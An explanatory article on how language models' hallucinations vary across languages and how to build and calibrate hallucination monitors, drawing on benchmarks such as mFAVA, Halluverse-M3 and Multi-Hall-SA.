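# How AI hallucinations differ between languages, and how to monitor for them

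## What a hallucination monitor does, and why language matters

Large language models sometimes produce fluent text that is false or that departs from a text they were meant to follow. Researchers call such output a hallucination. A hallucination monitor is software that estimates how likely each of a model's outputs is to contain a hallucination and acts on the suspicious ones. It may block an answer, attach a warning or send the answer to a person. Most evaluations of hallucination cover only English, as Thoresen and Smart (2026) note in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, so it is unclear how far the results of those evaluations hold for languages with less data.

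A model can get a fact right in one language and wrong in another. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for the capital of Irion County, which is in Texas. The model gave the right answer, Mertzon, in English and German. It answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali, and its Urdu answer was also wrong. Albemarle and Harbor Beach are real American towns, so a reader couldn't tell from the wording that either answer was wrong. Across the study's questions about capitals, the model was right 86% of the time in English. Relative to that figure, its accuracy was 14% lower in German, 49% in Hindi, 57% in Bengali and 64% in Urdu.

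Part of that gap may come from the measurement. Datta and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to translate the questions and reference answers out of English, and they counted an answer as correct only if it contained the reference answer as an exact string. When they checked 50 answers about capitals by hand in each language, the exact-string results matched the human verdicts 90% of the time in English and 80 to 82% in the other four languages. Outside English, most of the errors were correct answers rejected for a variant spelling of the name. These errors are too few to explain the drops in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but they might explain much of the drop in German.

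### False about the world, or unfaithful to a text

The Hindi answer about Irion County is wrong about the world, while other outputs are wrong about a text the model was given. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind of error factuality hallucination and the second faithfulness hallucination. One of its factuality examples is the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which there is no evidence. One of its faithfulness examples is a summary that puts the source of the Nile in "mountain ranges", when the original passage puts it in the Great Lakes region of central Africa. An output can also be true but unfaithful. In another of the survey's examples, the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies, in English, that the capital of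 France is Paris.

A faithfulness check compares the output with a text the operator already has, but a factuality check needs an outside source of truth, such as an encyclopedia, a search engine or another model. All of these tend to be weaker in smaller languages.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) disputes this use of the word, arguing that hallucination should mean inconsistency with the model's input or its training data, and that truth about the world is a separate problem. In one hypothetical example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers "Tokyo". The answer is false, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. In another, a model reads a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, but answers "Paris". That is a hallucination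 because it contradicts the document, even though Paris is correct. The paper separates the two problems partly because their remedies differ. Declining to answer when uncertain reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge, whereas giving it up-to-date documents adds knowledge.

Both usages are current. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) keeps hallucination and factuality apart, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats factuality errors as one type of hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) had already noted confusion over the word "fact", which some researchers took to mean world knowledge and others took to mean the source text. The second meaning makes factuality the same as faithfulness.

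The broader definition works better for a monitor. A wrong capital misleads the user whatever the training data contained, and an operator can rarely search that data. Even Bang and colleagues had to assume that the data included Wikipedia. The Irion County errors probably count as hallucinations under either definition, because the correct English answer is good evidence that the training data contained the fact.

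A terminological error is a specialised term that the model renders wrongly, inconsistently or against an agreed glossary. In English contract law, "consideration" means what each party gives in exchange for the other's promise. A translation that uses the everyday word for "careful thought" can be grammatical but still change the clause's meaning. Some of these errors are also faithfulness hallucinations, but not all. If a glossary prescribes one of two acceptable terms and the model uses the other, the translation keeps the meaning, but the client still has to correct it.

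### Resource level

Researchers call the amount of usable text and labelled data in a language its resource level. This varies greatly between languages, with English at the high end. Nobody can measure it directly, so studies rely on proxies. Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, used two: a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and the number of articles in its Wikipedia. Sindhi, near the low end, had about 18,000 Wikipedia articles.

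These proxies measure raw text. They leave out labelled data (outputs already marked as right or wrong), which can be harder to find than raw text when building a monitor. Labels are called gold if people made them and silver if a model did. Ul Islam and colleagues worked in 30 languages but collected gold labels in only five, all high-resource (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish), because human annotation in all 30 would have cost too much.

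The evidence is mixed on whether models hallucinate more in lower-resource languages, as the Irion County example might suggest. Thoresen and Smart found higher rates in these languages, with the highest in Icelandic, while ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between hallucination rates and either of their proxies for a language's resources.

### From a score to an alarm

The detector is the part of a monitor that produces the score. Some detectors read the model's internal activations as it generates an answer. Others collect many answers from the model to the same question and measure how much they disagree. A detector can also be a separate model that compares the answer with a reference article and marks the error span, the exact stretch of text that is wrong. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade another model's output.

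A score alone changes nothing. The operator has to choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm, and decide what happens then. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 answers in one language, of which 100 contain a hallucination:

| | Hallucinated | Correct | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| No alarm | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of real errors that raise an alarm, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that raise an alarm, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Lowering the threshold flags more errors but also more correct answers, so recall and the false-alarm rate rise together.

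Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that contain a hallucination, which is not a property of the detector. In the table it is 10%. Suppose a second language has the same recall and false-alarm rate but a base rate of 2%. Of 1,000 answers, 20 contain a hallucination, and the monitor catches 16 of them. It also raises 49 false alarms, so precision falls to about 25%. A reviewer in that language would find that about three in four alarms are false, even though the detector works just as well there.

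Researchers often compare detectors using the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Datta and colleagues chose it because they often had very unequal numbers of right and wrong answers, which can make accuracy misleading. If 90% of answers are right, a detector that never raises an alarm is 90% accurate even though it catches no wrong answers.

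AUROC depends only on the order of scores within one language, so it doesn't show whether the same threshold will work in another. For example, a detector might score right answers near 0.2 and wrong ones near 0.6 in German, but right ones near 0.5 and wrong ones near 0.9 in Urdu. The AUROC would be equally high in both languages, but a threshold of 0.4 would work well in German and flag almost every answer in Urdu.

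### What translation research contributes

Shifts of this kind occur in a related field, machine translation evaluation. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine automatic metrics on translations of controlled quality and found cross-lingual scoring bias, meaning that translations of equal quality received different scores in different languages. It proposes normalising the scores so that their distributions line up.

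Machine translation researchers have been testing automatic scores against human judgement for about two decades, mostly through the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). WMT runs open competitions called shared tasks, and *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, March 2026) announced the 21st edition of the main one. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) measured how well automatic metrics correlated with human judgements in eight language pairs, all between English and French, German, Spanish or Czech. By 2025 the test covered 16 pairs, including English to Bhojpuri and English to Maasai, and *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic raters. For 14 of the pairs, human annotators marked where the errors were in each translation and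 scored it from 0 to 100. Each translation got two such judgements, so researchers could measure how closely people agree with each other and therefore how much agreement to expect from a machine.

Many translation metrics compare the output with a human reference translation, which a monitor on a live service doesn't have. Monitoring is closer to quality estimation (QE), which scores a translation using only the source and the translation itself. Lavie and colleagues illustrate QE with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" The English is fluent, so the errors can be found only by comparing it with the source.

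The 2026 evaluation campaign (WMT, 2026) came even closer to what a monitor does by adding a yes-or-no task, which is to judge whether a translation is free of errors, so that it could be published without further human work. The organisers rank entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient, a single figure computed from all four inner cells of a table like the one above. The campaign covered 21 language pairs, including English to Northern Sámi and English to Ladin, and has a separate shared task on terminology.

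This work is a limited guide to monitoring. Translation always comes with a source text, so the results apply to faithfulness and terminology, and much less to questions like the one about Irion County. Lavie and colleagues also found that, after two decades of effort, automatic scores still correlate poorly with human judgement in low-resource languages.

### Four designs

Someone who has to monitor a model in many languages can build the system in four main ways.

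The cheapest option is a shared monitor, with one detector and one threshold for every language. It relies on a score of, say, 0.7 meaning the same thing in Urdu as in English. How well it works depends heavily on the training data. A team may train the detector on English examples alone and hope that it works in other languages (cross-lingual transfer), or it may add labelled examples in the languages it will monitor (in-language data). Datta and colleagues tried both, and their English-only detectors lost far more accuracy in other languages than those with mixed training. Even with good training data, accuracy may still vary by language. The detector in *MultiHaluDet* (2026) was nearly as accurate in French as in English, weaker in Bangla and weakest in Amharic.

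A shared detector with a separate threshold for each language takes a little more work. The team has people label a sample of outputs in each language, looks at how the scores are distributed, and sets the threshold that gives an acceptable balance of missed errors and false alarms. This corrects for shifted scores like those in the German and Urdu illustration, and it lets the team allow for different base rates. It doesn't help in a language where the scores for right and wrong answers overlap completely, because no threshold can separate them.

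In that case a team might train a separate detector for each language. Each detector can then fit its language's script, grammar and typical errors, but it needs enough labelled examples, and those are hardest to find in the languages where the shared detector is most likely to fail. Separate detectors may also be no more accurate than a joint one. Ul Islam and colleagues trained 30 single-language detectors and one joint detector, and the joint one did better in all five languages with gold labels. However, their training examples were machine translations from English, so the result doesn't show whether single-language detectors would do better if trained on native text.

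The last design translates the question and the answer into English and checks them with an English detector. This should work well for Irion County, because the Hindi answer becomes the English claim that the capital is Albemarle, and the model that produced it answers correctly when the question is in English. But the check depends on an accurate translation. When Datta and colleagues prepared their questions, some of the systems they tried turned the company name "Future Shop" into the Hindi for "shop of the future". A similar mistake in translating into English would leave the detector checking a claim that wasn't in the original answer. Translation can also hide errors, for example by replacing a badly chosen legal term with the right English one.

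A team can mix these designs, for instance by running a shared monitor for most languages and a more expensive design for the rest. It has to find out whether one monitor can serve every language and, if not, which languages need their own checks.

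## Listing the kinds of error to look for in each language

To find out which languages need their own checks, a team first needs a list of errors to look for, because no single check catches them all. Comparing an answer with an encyclopedia will catch a wrong capital city, but not a correct answer written in the wrong language. A common starting point is *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024), which sorts hallucinations into six kinds: wrong entity, wrong relation, contradiction, invention, subjective statement and unverifiable claim. Ul Islam and colleagues used these six kinds to label mFAVA, their multilingual test set. The working list below drops subjective statements, such as "Chocolate is the best flavor", because an opinion can't be false. It adds wrong numbers, wrong terms and several errors known from translation research.

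- Wrong entity. The text names the wrong person, place or organisation. Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, asked an Arabic model which Companion of the Prophet Muhammad had received a particular prayer from him. It named Mu'adh ibn Jabal, but the answer was Abdullah ibn Abbas.
- Wrong relation. The names are right but the link between them is wrong, as in "Barack Obama is the wife of Michelle Obama", an example from the labelling instructions of ul Islam and colleagues.
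- Invented content. An English speaker mentions getting a television box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation adds that it came from Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, collected this case and thousands of others.
- Contradiction. The whole statement goes against the evidence. The labelling instructions for mFAVA give "The sun rises in the west".
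- Unverifiable claim. The reference neither confirms the statement nor rules it out. A model might write that a village had forty looms in 1780 when the reference article covers only the church.
- Wrong number. The Arabic model correctly named the chapter of the Qur'an with two places for prostration, but put them in verses 18 and 29 instead of 18 and 77.
- Wrong term. A medical leaflet warns of a stroke, and the translation uses the word for a blow. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) gives mistranslated local and cultural terms a category of their own, separate from substituted names. Catching a wrong term usually takes a glossary.
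- Omission. The translation leaves out part of the source, which Dale, Voita and colleagues, in *HalOmi*, treat as a separate error from hallucination. If a leaflet loses the words "for adults only", everything left on the page may still be correct.
- Detached output. The text is fluent but has little or nothing to do with the source. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, found translation systems that returned the same abusive text for several unrelated sentences.
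- Repetition loop. After correctly translating a sentence about a hotel into Chinese, a model in the collection of Wu and colleagues went on to print one character over and over.
- Wrong language, dialect or script. Told to translate a chat message into Chinese, a model paraphrased it in English. A model might also use Brazilian Portuguese for a client who wanted European Portuguese, or write Hindi in Latin letters.

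These kinds of error overlap. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* classes a false sentence as an entity error if changing one entity would make it true, and as a contradiction if no small edit would. By that test, "The sun rises in the west" may not be a contradiction, since changing one word makes it true. The Arabic model also named Setif in Algeria as the Arab Capital of Culture for 2024. Tripoli in Lebanon held the title that year, and Setif held it in 2007. Bekhouche and colleagues class this as a date error, but "wrong entity" would be just as reasonable.

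Their annotators agreed more on whether an answer was wrong than on how it was wrong. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination and 0.80 for the kind of hallucination, using the most detailed categories. Datasets also use different labels for similar errors. *Mycelium* (2026) matches "Baseless Information" in one dataset with "Out-of-Article" in another and "Unwanted Extrinsic" in a third, which all roughly mean an unsupported addition. If a team takes its Hindi counts from one dataset and its Turkish counts from another, the differences it finds may therefore come from the labels rather than the errors themselves.

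The number of unverifiable claims depends on the reference as well as the model. A short encyclopedia article confirms fewer statements than a long one. If a model wrote the same biography in English and Sindhi, and the team checked each version against Wikipedia in the same language, the Sindhi version would probably seem to contain more unverifiable claims.

### Errors that are rare in English

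Wrong facts, wrong numbers, wrong terms and omissions occur in every language. Repetition loops occur in English, and *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) also found them in texts that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 wrote in low-resource languages. It counted a text as degenerate if it had at least ten repeating four-word sequences.

Output in the wrong language is mainly a problem outside English, because models tend to fall back on English. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) describes it as more prevalent in low-resource languages. As *OLA* (2026) notes, it can affect a whole response, a sentence or a single word. One common measure, the line-level pass rate, is the share of responses in which every line is in the language the user wanted. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) applies it to 15 languages. This measure usually misses single-word errors, because software that identifies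 the language of a line tends to overlook one foreign word in it. Some users mix two languages in one message without saying which they want back, so a monitor needs a rule for which reply language counts as wrong.

Automatic checks can also raise false alarms when languages are similar. Wu and colleagues found that models asked for Portuguese often produced Spanish, and models asked for Japanese often produced Chinese, but some of those outputs may have been correct. In one example, a model had to translate a heading about small arms, followed by two dates, into Japanese. Wu and colleagues classed the result, 小型武器 with the dates in year-month-day form, as Chinese. But 小型武器 is also the standard Japanese term for small arms, and Japanese uses the same date format, so a text that short can belong to both languages. Dialects are even harder to tell apart. The LLM judges in that study returned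 a two-letter language code, which is the same for Brazilian and European Portuguese.

A scoring program that ignores language can count a correct answer in the wrong language or script as a false one. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant Hindi sentence before each of 500 English trivia questions. Although the sentence told the model to ignore it, Llama-3.1-8B used Devanagari, the script of Hindi, in 58% of its answers. Its apparent hallucination rate, based on exact matches with the English answers, rose from 41.6% to 71.0%. The researchers read the answers and found that 120 were correct but in the wrong script, such as "Colombia" in Devanagari. Counting those as correct lowered the rate to 47.0%, so the script accounted for about four fifths of the rise. The other four models rarely switched script,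 but three of them declined to answer much more often. A monitor should therefore check language and facts separately, or it will send correct answers to the wrong kind of reviewer.

Models make errors with numbers in every language, but some of the causes don't arise when a model works only in English. Chinese speakers count large quantities in units of ten thousand, so 1.2 million is 120 of those units. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested translation between Chinese and English on business data and found that Llama 3.1 8B had error rates as high as 20% on numbers with large units. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) tested models on 30 values written in 20 numeral scripts. When a model couldn't identify the script, it usually couldn't convert the number either.

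Calendars cause the opposite problem, a false alarm. A monitor that compares digits would flag a date in the Islamic calendar given in place of a Gregorian one, even if both identified the same event. Bekhouche and colleagues accepted such dates. There is little research on such conventions. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026) found only one earlier systematic study of number translation, by Tang and colleagues, which left out local conventions.

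### How often models make each kind of error

A language can look worse than English because models make more errors in it or because its errors are harder to detect. Measuring how often each kind of error occurs requires errors that models made on their own.

In 2023 Guerreiro and colleagues studied such errors in M2M-100, a family of dedicated translation systems covering 100 languages. They tested three sizes of it, plus a smaller system derived from it, by translating Wikipedia sentences in 32 languages into and out of English. They used ALTI+, which measures how much a translation depends on its source sentence, to find detached output. They found loops by comparing the most repeated four-word sequence in the translation with the most repeated one in the source. They used the definition of hallucination from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022), which excludes mistranslated names.

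On average, the largest M2M-100 model hallucinated in 11.2% of translations for low-resource pairs, 0.03% for mid-resource pairs and none for high-resource pairs. The median rate for low-resource pairs was 2.2%, so a few very bad pairs pulled the average up. Detached output was more common in low-resource pairs, while loops were the main kind of hallucination elsewhere. The mid-sized model hallucinated in 4.1% of translations out of English and 2.3% of those into English, and over 90% of the wrong-language hallucinations were in translations out of English.

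These figures depend on the detector. The researchers set the ALTI+ threshold on high-resource translations and then used it for every language, as a shared monitor does. If scores run lower in small languages for reasons other than hallucination, part of the gap is an artefact. As a safeguard, they discarded flagged translations that did well on either of two other quality measures, though those measures may also score small languages unfairly low. The rise from 0.03% to 11% is probably too large for the threshold to explain, but the exact rates are less reliable than the direction. Annotators still marked whole-segment failures in English-to-Maasai translations at WMT in 2025.

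General language models make different errors. Guerreiro and colleagues also gave the March 2023 version of ChatGPT English sentences with small faults such as misspellings. It produced none of the loops common in the older systems, but it often wrote in the wrong language, kept generating text past the end of the source or returned a message that it could not translate the sentence. It also hallucinated more in mid-resource languages (0.18%) than in low-resource ones (0.06%), the reverse of the usual pattern. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes a subtler error in language models' translations, fluent additions that are only partly detached from the source.

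By 2025 leading models hardly ever failed the older translation tests, so Wu and colleagues collected new failures. Four commercial models each translated 370,000 English texts into each of 11 languages. LLM judges flagged possible hallucinations, and professional linguists confirmed 5,435. Portuguese had 1,025, Japanese 784, Vietnamese 698 and Chinese 51. All 11 languages are high-resource and received equal numbers of texts, so neither resource level nor sample size explains the twentyfold difference between Portuguese and Chinese. Similarity to another language probably explains some of the variation, and misidentified short texts may have inflated the Japanese count.

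The mix of errors also depended heavily on the model. Invented additions made up 68.8% of the hallucinations from Qwen3-Max, whereas 69.2% of those from GPT-4o-mini were in the wrong language. A team that replaces its model should therefore count each kind of error again, even if its languages stay the same.

For question answering, the closest evidence is *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 36,047 questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. Its nine categories include general facts, facts about India, mathematics and questions with a false premise. The researchers tested 14 open models on 10,265 of the questions. Most of the questions are machine translations from English, and bilingual annotators reviewed only about a tenth of the items.

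Every model had instructions to answer in the language of the question. When the rest of the prompt was in English, the share of answers in the wrong language ranged from 22% for one Gemma 3 model to 47% for the smallest Gemma 3 model. Writing the whole prompt in the language of the question lowered that share for 11 of the 14 models, but it also lowered the accuracy score for 13 of the 14, so reducing one kind of error can increase another.

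The benchmark's primary score, averaged over all models and categories, was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language-corrected score, which compares each wrong-language answer with the correct answer in the language the model used, averaged 0.385. This score also accepts close spellings, so the gain isn't all due to language. The difference was largest in general questions about technology and the internet, where 46% of answers were in the wrong language and the score rose from 0.09 to 0.51. Models evidently answered many of these questions correctly but in the wrong language. Some of the answers flagged as wrong-language may have been product names that Indian writers normally leave in Latin letters.

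The corrected scores suggest that the mix of factual errors also changes between languages. Mathematics scores were about 0.23 in every language, perhaps partly because the answers were numerals, which need no translation. On questions with a false premise, such as "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?" (Indian states have chief ministers), the average was 0.57 in English but about 0.38 in the Indian languages, where models were worse at noticing the error.

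Differences of this size can also arise within one language. Bekhouche and colleagues labelled 2,419 error spans from a single Arabic model answering questions in four subjects. Wrong facts, such as a false date or name, made up 92.6% of the errors in science. In Islamic knowledge, 60.9% of the errors involved evidence, such as a real saying credited to the wrong source, and in geography, 28.7% were inventions. If a team's Arabic users ask mostly about religion and its German users mostly about chemistry, the errors will differ between the two languages even if the model handles both the same way. A fair comparison therefore requires asking the same questions in both languages.

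### How hard each kind is to find

In two other benchmarks, researchers plant errors in correct text, which lets them test detectors on the same error in several languages. But they also choose how many of each kind to plant, so the totals don't measure how often models make each kind of error.

Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built the *Halluverse-M3* benchmark from English answers to factual questions and English summaries of dialogues. They machine-translated these into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and native speakers removed the bad translations. A language model then planted one error in each text: a wrong entity, a wrong relation or an unsupported new statement (called a "sentence error"). Two native speakers per language checked the results. Planted relation errors often broke the grammar in Turkish and Hindi, so those languages have fewer of them.

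The researchers gave 14 models the original and the altered text and asked which of the three kinds of error had been planted. GPT-4o scored best, but it had also planted the errors. The runner-up, GPT-4.1, had these accuracies (in %) on question answering:

| Planted error | English | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | 95.0 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 88.3 |
| Relation | 85.1 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 77.6 |
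| Sentence | 72.8 | 69.8 | 68.6 | 65.8 |

The kinds of error rank in the same order of difficulty in all four languages. Scores are about 7 points lower in Hindi than in English for each kind of error, and about 22 points lower for sentence errors than for entity errors in each language. Summaries are harder throughout, but the drop from English to Hindi is still about 8 points for each kind of error. On this evidence, the kind of error matters more than the language. But the test is easier than monitoring in one respect, because the model sees the correct text next to the altered one.

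*Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) tested whether four fairly small open models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, could identify false statements without any reference text. The statements came from South African government web pages that exist in English and in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi or Sesotho. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted facts that appeared in both versions of a page and planted the same error in both, changing a time, an entity, a number or a location. Each language has 3,500 statements, half of them false.

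They did worse in all four South African languages. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure. Averaged over the models, it fell by about 9 points from English to isiXhosa and 16 points from English to Sepedi. The drop also varied with the kind of error, as the F1 scores (in %) of the best model, Gemma 3, show:

| Planted error | English | Average of the four South African languages | Gap in points |
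| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 89.3 | 83.1 | 6 |
| Location | 83.5 | 71.4 | 12 |
| Time | 85.3 | 72.4 | 13 |
| Entity | 84.1 | 68.3 | 16 |

The location scores may be less reliable, because changing a location does not always make a sentence false. In one example, the benchmark changes "SASSA offices in Pretoria process social grant applications" to refer to Durban. The new sentence is probably also true, since SASSA, the social security agency, has offices across the country. The good result for numbers may not carry over to languages that use their own numerals, since a figure such as 3.5% looks the same in isiXhosa as in English.

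The results from the two benchmarks seem to conflict, since the loss outside English was nearly the same for every kind of error in Halluverse-M3 but much larger for entities in Multi-Hall-SA. The most likely explanation is that Halluverse-M3 shows the model a correct reference text, so it only has to read the language, while in Multi-Hall-SA it must also recall who does what in South African government. A second experiment by Ralethe and Buys supports this. When they gave Gemma 3 relevant facts from a knowledge base, its gap for entities shrank from 16 points to 6, and the gaps for the other three kinds fell to between 4 and 5. They describe this as close to perfect retrieval, so the improvement in a live service will probably be smaller. Still, if wrong names are poorly detected in a language, a better reference source may help more than a separate detector.

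In the South African languages, the detectors missed 21.7% of the false statements they had caught in English but wrongly flagged only 4.7% of the true statements they had accepted in English. A monitor built on these detectors would therefore raise fewer alarms in Sepedi than in English for the same errors, and an operator who judged by the number of alarms would conclude that the Sepedi output was more accurate.

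## Building labelled test data in each language

An operator can discover missed errors like those in Sepedi only by testing the detector on outputs whose errors are already known. To build this test data, a team can have native speakers mark the errors in real model answers, have a model insert errors into correct text, or machine-translate an English test set. Using native speakers costs the most, but the other two methods can make the detector's scores look worse in one language than another for reasons unrelated to the detector.

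### Real errors marked by native speakers

The usual way to build a labelled test set is to collect questions, have language models answer them, and ask people to mark the wrong parts of each answer. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* built its English test set, FAVA, this way, with answers from three models. Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 shared task, used real model answers in 14 languages.

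These answers are unedited, so they show the model's actual error rate and mix of errors, at least for the questions asked. A team needs that error rate to calculate a monitor's precision and can't get it from planted errors.

The drawback is that annotators spend most of their time on correct text. If 5% of answers contain a hallucination, they read 20 answers on average to find one, and rare kinds of error may hardly appear. The data also goes out of date when the team replaces its model, since the new one may make different errors.

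### Planted errors and the mFAVA test set

Planting errors avoids much of this expense, because whoever plants an error knows where it is. Ul Islam and colleagues built mFAVA this way, as a step towards estimating hallucination rates in 30 languages. They took 300 questions, half from FAVA and half from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a short answer in the target language from a reference passage. It then inserted and tagged errors in the answer, using a separate prompt for each of the six FAVA error types. These tags are the silver labels, and they cost about $77 per language.

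For the gold labels, the researchers recruited five bilingual annotators in each of five high-resource languages. The annotators saw GPT-4's altered passages without the tags, along with the English Wikipedia article, and marked whatever they thought was wrong. All five labelled the same 50 passages, and then each labelled 50 more alone. This cost $4,581, or about $916 per language, roughly 12 times the price of the silver labels. Recruitment was slow even in these languages, and most people who passed the screening test left because the work was demanding.

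ul Islam and colleagues describe the annotators' agreement on which words were wrong, measured with Cohen's kappa, as "satisfactory to good" in all five languages. Agreement on the type of error was lower, below 80%. On average the annotators agreed more with GPT-4 than with one another, which might seem to vouch for the silver labels. But the selection process favoured that result. Candidates had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4's labels on ten passages to join the study, and for the 50 shared passages the researchers kept the labels of whichever annotator agreed with GPT-4 most.

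Even so, the choice of labels makes a large difference to how good a detector looks. The researchers trained one detector on all 30 languages and scored it word by word (strictly, token by token) against both sets of labels:

| | F1, silver labels | F1, gold labels | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 89.5 | 65.0 | 24.5 |
| Russian | 89.1 | 65.5 | 23.6 |
| Turkish | 86.4 | 72.5 | 13.9 |
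| Arabic | 82.5 | 61.6 | 20.9 |
| Chinese | 69.7 | 58.7 | 11.0 |

Both columns use the same passages, so the drop comes from disagreement over which words are wrong. The detector was trained on errors planted in the same way, so it had partly learned what GPT-4 tags as an error. Ul Islam and colleagues attribute its better score on the silver labels to this training.

The ranking of the languages also changes, with German dropping from first on silver labels to third on gold and Turkish rising from third to first. A team with only silver labels would have wrongly worried about Turkish before German. In German, precision fell from 92% to 58% and recall from 88% to 74%, so the main problem is false alarms. In Arabic, precision fell from 93% to 74% and recall from 75% to 53%, so the detector misses nearly half of the words that people marked. The two languages might need different thresholds,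 which would not have been clear from the silver labels.

The gold scores may still be too high, because they also come from planted errors, many of which were crude. Of the errors they marked, annotators rated 46.5% as unlikely or very unlikely to fool a reader and 40.5% as likely or very likely. ul Islam and colleagues report that more than half were convincing, but that includes the 13% rated neutral. A plausible wrong answer, such as naming Harbor Beach as a county seat in Texas, is probably harder to catch than many of the planted errors.

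The gold labels also include counts by type, and it is tempting to read them as a profile of each language's errors:

| | German | Chinese | Russian | Turkish | Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | 546 | 264 | 184 | 149 | 144 |
| Relation | 25 | 18 | 65 | 27 | 10 |
| Invented | 311 | 259 | 188 | 288 | 171 |
| Contradiction | 324 | 282 | 287 | 244 | 123 |
| Unverifiable | 333 | 265 | 211 | 161 | 150 |
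| Subjective | 238 | 139 | 153 | 149 | 69 |
| Total | 1,777 | 1,227 | 1,088 | 1,018 | 667 |

Entity errors make up 31% of the errors in German and 17% in Russian. Because these errors were planted, the percentages don't measure how often models get names wrong. They depend on the prompts given to GPT-4, how well it followed them in each language, what the annotators noticed, and which labels they preferred.

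People and GPT-4 may label the same error differently. Across the 30 languages, GPT-4 tagged 22% of its planted errors as relation errors, making them the second most common type. In the five gold languages, people gave that label to only 2.5% of the errors they marked, making it the rarest. They labelled 22% as contradictions, compared with 10% in the silver data. The two sets of languages differ, but the size of the gap suggests that people saw contradictions where GPT-4 had meant to plant wrong relations.

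The method does not work in languages that the model planting the errors writes badly. Ul Islam and colleagues wanted to cover more language families, but they left out languages such as Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil because GPT-4 and Gemini produced such poor text in them. Newer models write better in many languages, but planted errors are still likely to be least usable in the languages where human labels are also hardest to get.

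### What translation does to a test set

With a translated test set, a team can ask the same questions in every language and reuse the answer key from the English original. The team puts the questions to its model, uses the key to mark each answer right or wrong, and tests the hallucination detector on the labelled answers. This works only if each question still has the same answer after translation.

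The largest check of that assumption for European languages is *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026), which examines EU20, a set of five English benchmarks machine-translated into 20 languages with DeepL. It first checks for structural problems. In HellaSwag, where a model picks the best continuation of a passage, 327 of the 10,042 items had empty answer options in at least one language. In ARC, a set of school science questions, the worked examples shown before each test question mixed easy and hard items in every language except English, so English scores may not be comparable with the rest.

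Three language models then marked translation errors, and an item counted as clean if at least two of them found nothing wrong. The share of clean items was 73% in ARC, 66% in MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), 65% in TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), 57% in GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and only 19% in HellaSwag. Short, self-contained questions were translated best. Most errors of meaning were major. Translations into Germanic and Romance languages were generally cleaner than those into Baltic and Balkan languages, but the benchmark mattered far more than the language.

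These shares are probably too high. In a follow-up study, *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in 225 EU20 items, 25 in each of nine languages. The three judges from the first study, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Mistral Large, matched the linguists' error spans poorly, with F1 scores between 0.13 and 0.23. GPT-5.2 reached 0.55. Some of the mismatch is about where an error starts and ends, and with one linguist per language, the study can't show how well two linguists would have agreed. But GPT-5.2 also marked more errors. On a sample from ARC, MMLU and GSM8K, it marked at least one error in the translations behind 63% of the model answers in the analysis.

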